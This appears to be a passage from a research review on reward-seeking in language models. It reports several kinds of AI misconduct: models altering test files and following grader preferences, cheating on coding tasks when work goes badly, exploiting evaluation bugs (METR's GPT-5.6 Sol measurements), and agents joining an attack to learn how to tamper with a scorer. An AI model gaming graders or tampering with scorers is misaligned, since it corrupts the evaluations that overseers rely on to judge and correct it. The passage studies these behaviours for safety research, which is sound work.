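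The late copy resembles the agent that seeks reward in the current episode much more than the habit-driven models in the other experiments do. Its behavior changed when its beliefs about reward changed, even though the task stayed the same. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on behavior grew during training, though the growth was weaker and less certain in some of them. Behavior in conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed little, so a general improvement in absorbing documents doesn't seem to explain the trend.

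Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in an environment where they learned to alter test files. These models followed the grader's coding preferences more than the original models did. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, and a narrow habit of altering test files wouldn't make a model write its loops the way a grader prefers. Training on hacking therefore seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something more general than altering test files. Højmark and colleagues relate this to Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which found that rewarding unintended behavior can lead to broader misalignment.

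The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval only to avoid modification, because both would follow the grader. Following a grader is also not the same as tampering with it. The promise scenario doesn't provide the evidence Turner asked for, because the model earned the grader's approval by finishing the task and never had to choose reward without finishing it.

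The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The experimenters had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on another model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

Separate evidence suggests that some models represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues report, from Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model had presumably been using that representation to earn reward.

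### Cheating when a task goes badly

Some cheating may be a response to failure. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (*Breaking Bad*, 2026) used everyday stories, with no examples of hacking, to find an internal signal for a task that is going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the signal rose over the turns before a model cheated.

They then reduced the signal in Qwen3.6-27B, and the model cheated less. This worked better than reducing signals for desperation or for the impossibility of the task. When they reduced the first signal much further, the model began to misread failing tests as passing. The smaller reduction may therefore have worked partly by making the model more optimistic about its progress.

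This would fit a model whose goal is to complete the task and that cheats when it can't, but it would also fit a reward-seeker, which has more to gain from cheating when honest work is failing. The signal also wasn't specific to cheating in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, it separated runs with hacking from honest successes, but not from honest failures. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest using it to monitor models, though it would raise many false alarms for GPT-OSS-20B.

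*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that some frontier models also exploit a flawed score in its gridworlds without any training on the task. The models can't have learned this in the gridworlds, but it could come from general habits formed in earlier training. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a model that leaves its score alone may not have seen how to raise it.

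### Frontier models and their evaluators

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

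| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's abilities. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

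METR focused on capabilities and didn't try to find out why the model cheated, so these results are weak evidence about the model's motives. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in ways that its evaluators could detect. This is evidence that it differs from Cohen's far-sighted reward maximizer, an idealized agent that would behave well until it could tamper safely. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was overt, and says it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

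METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. This is close to Cohen's prediction that a capable agent will investigate where its reward comes from, although an agent that only wanted to pass the evaluation would have had the same reason to investigate the scorer.
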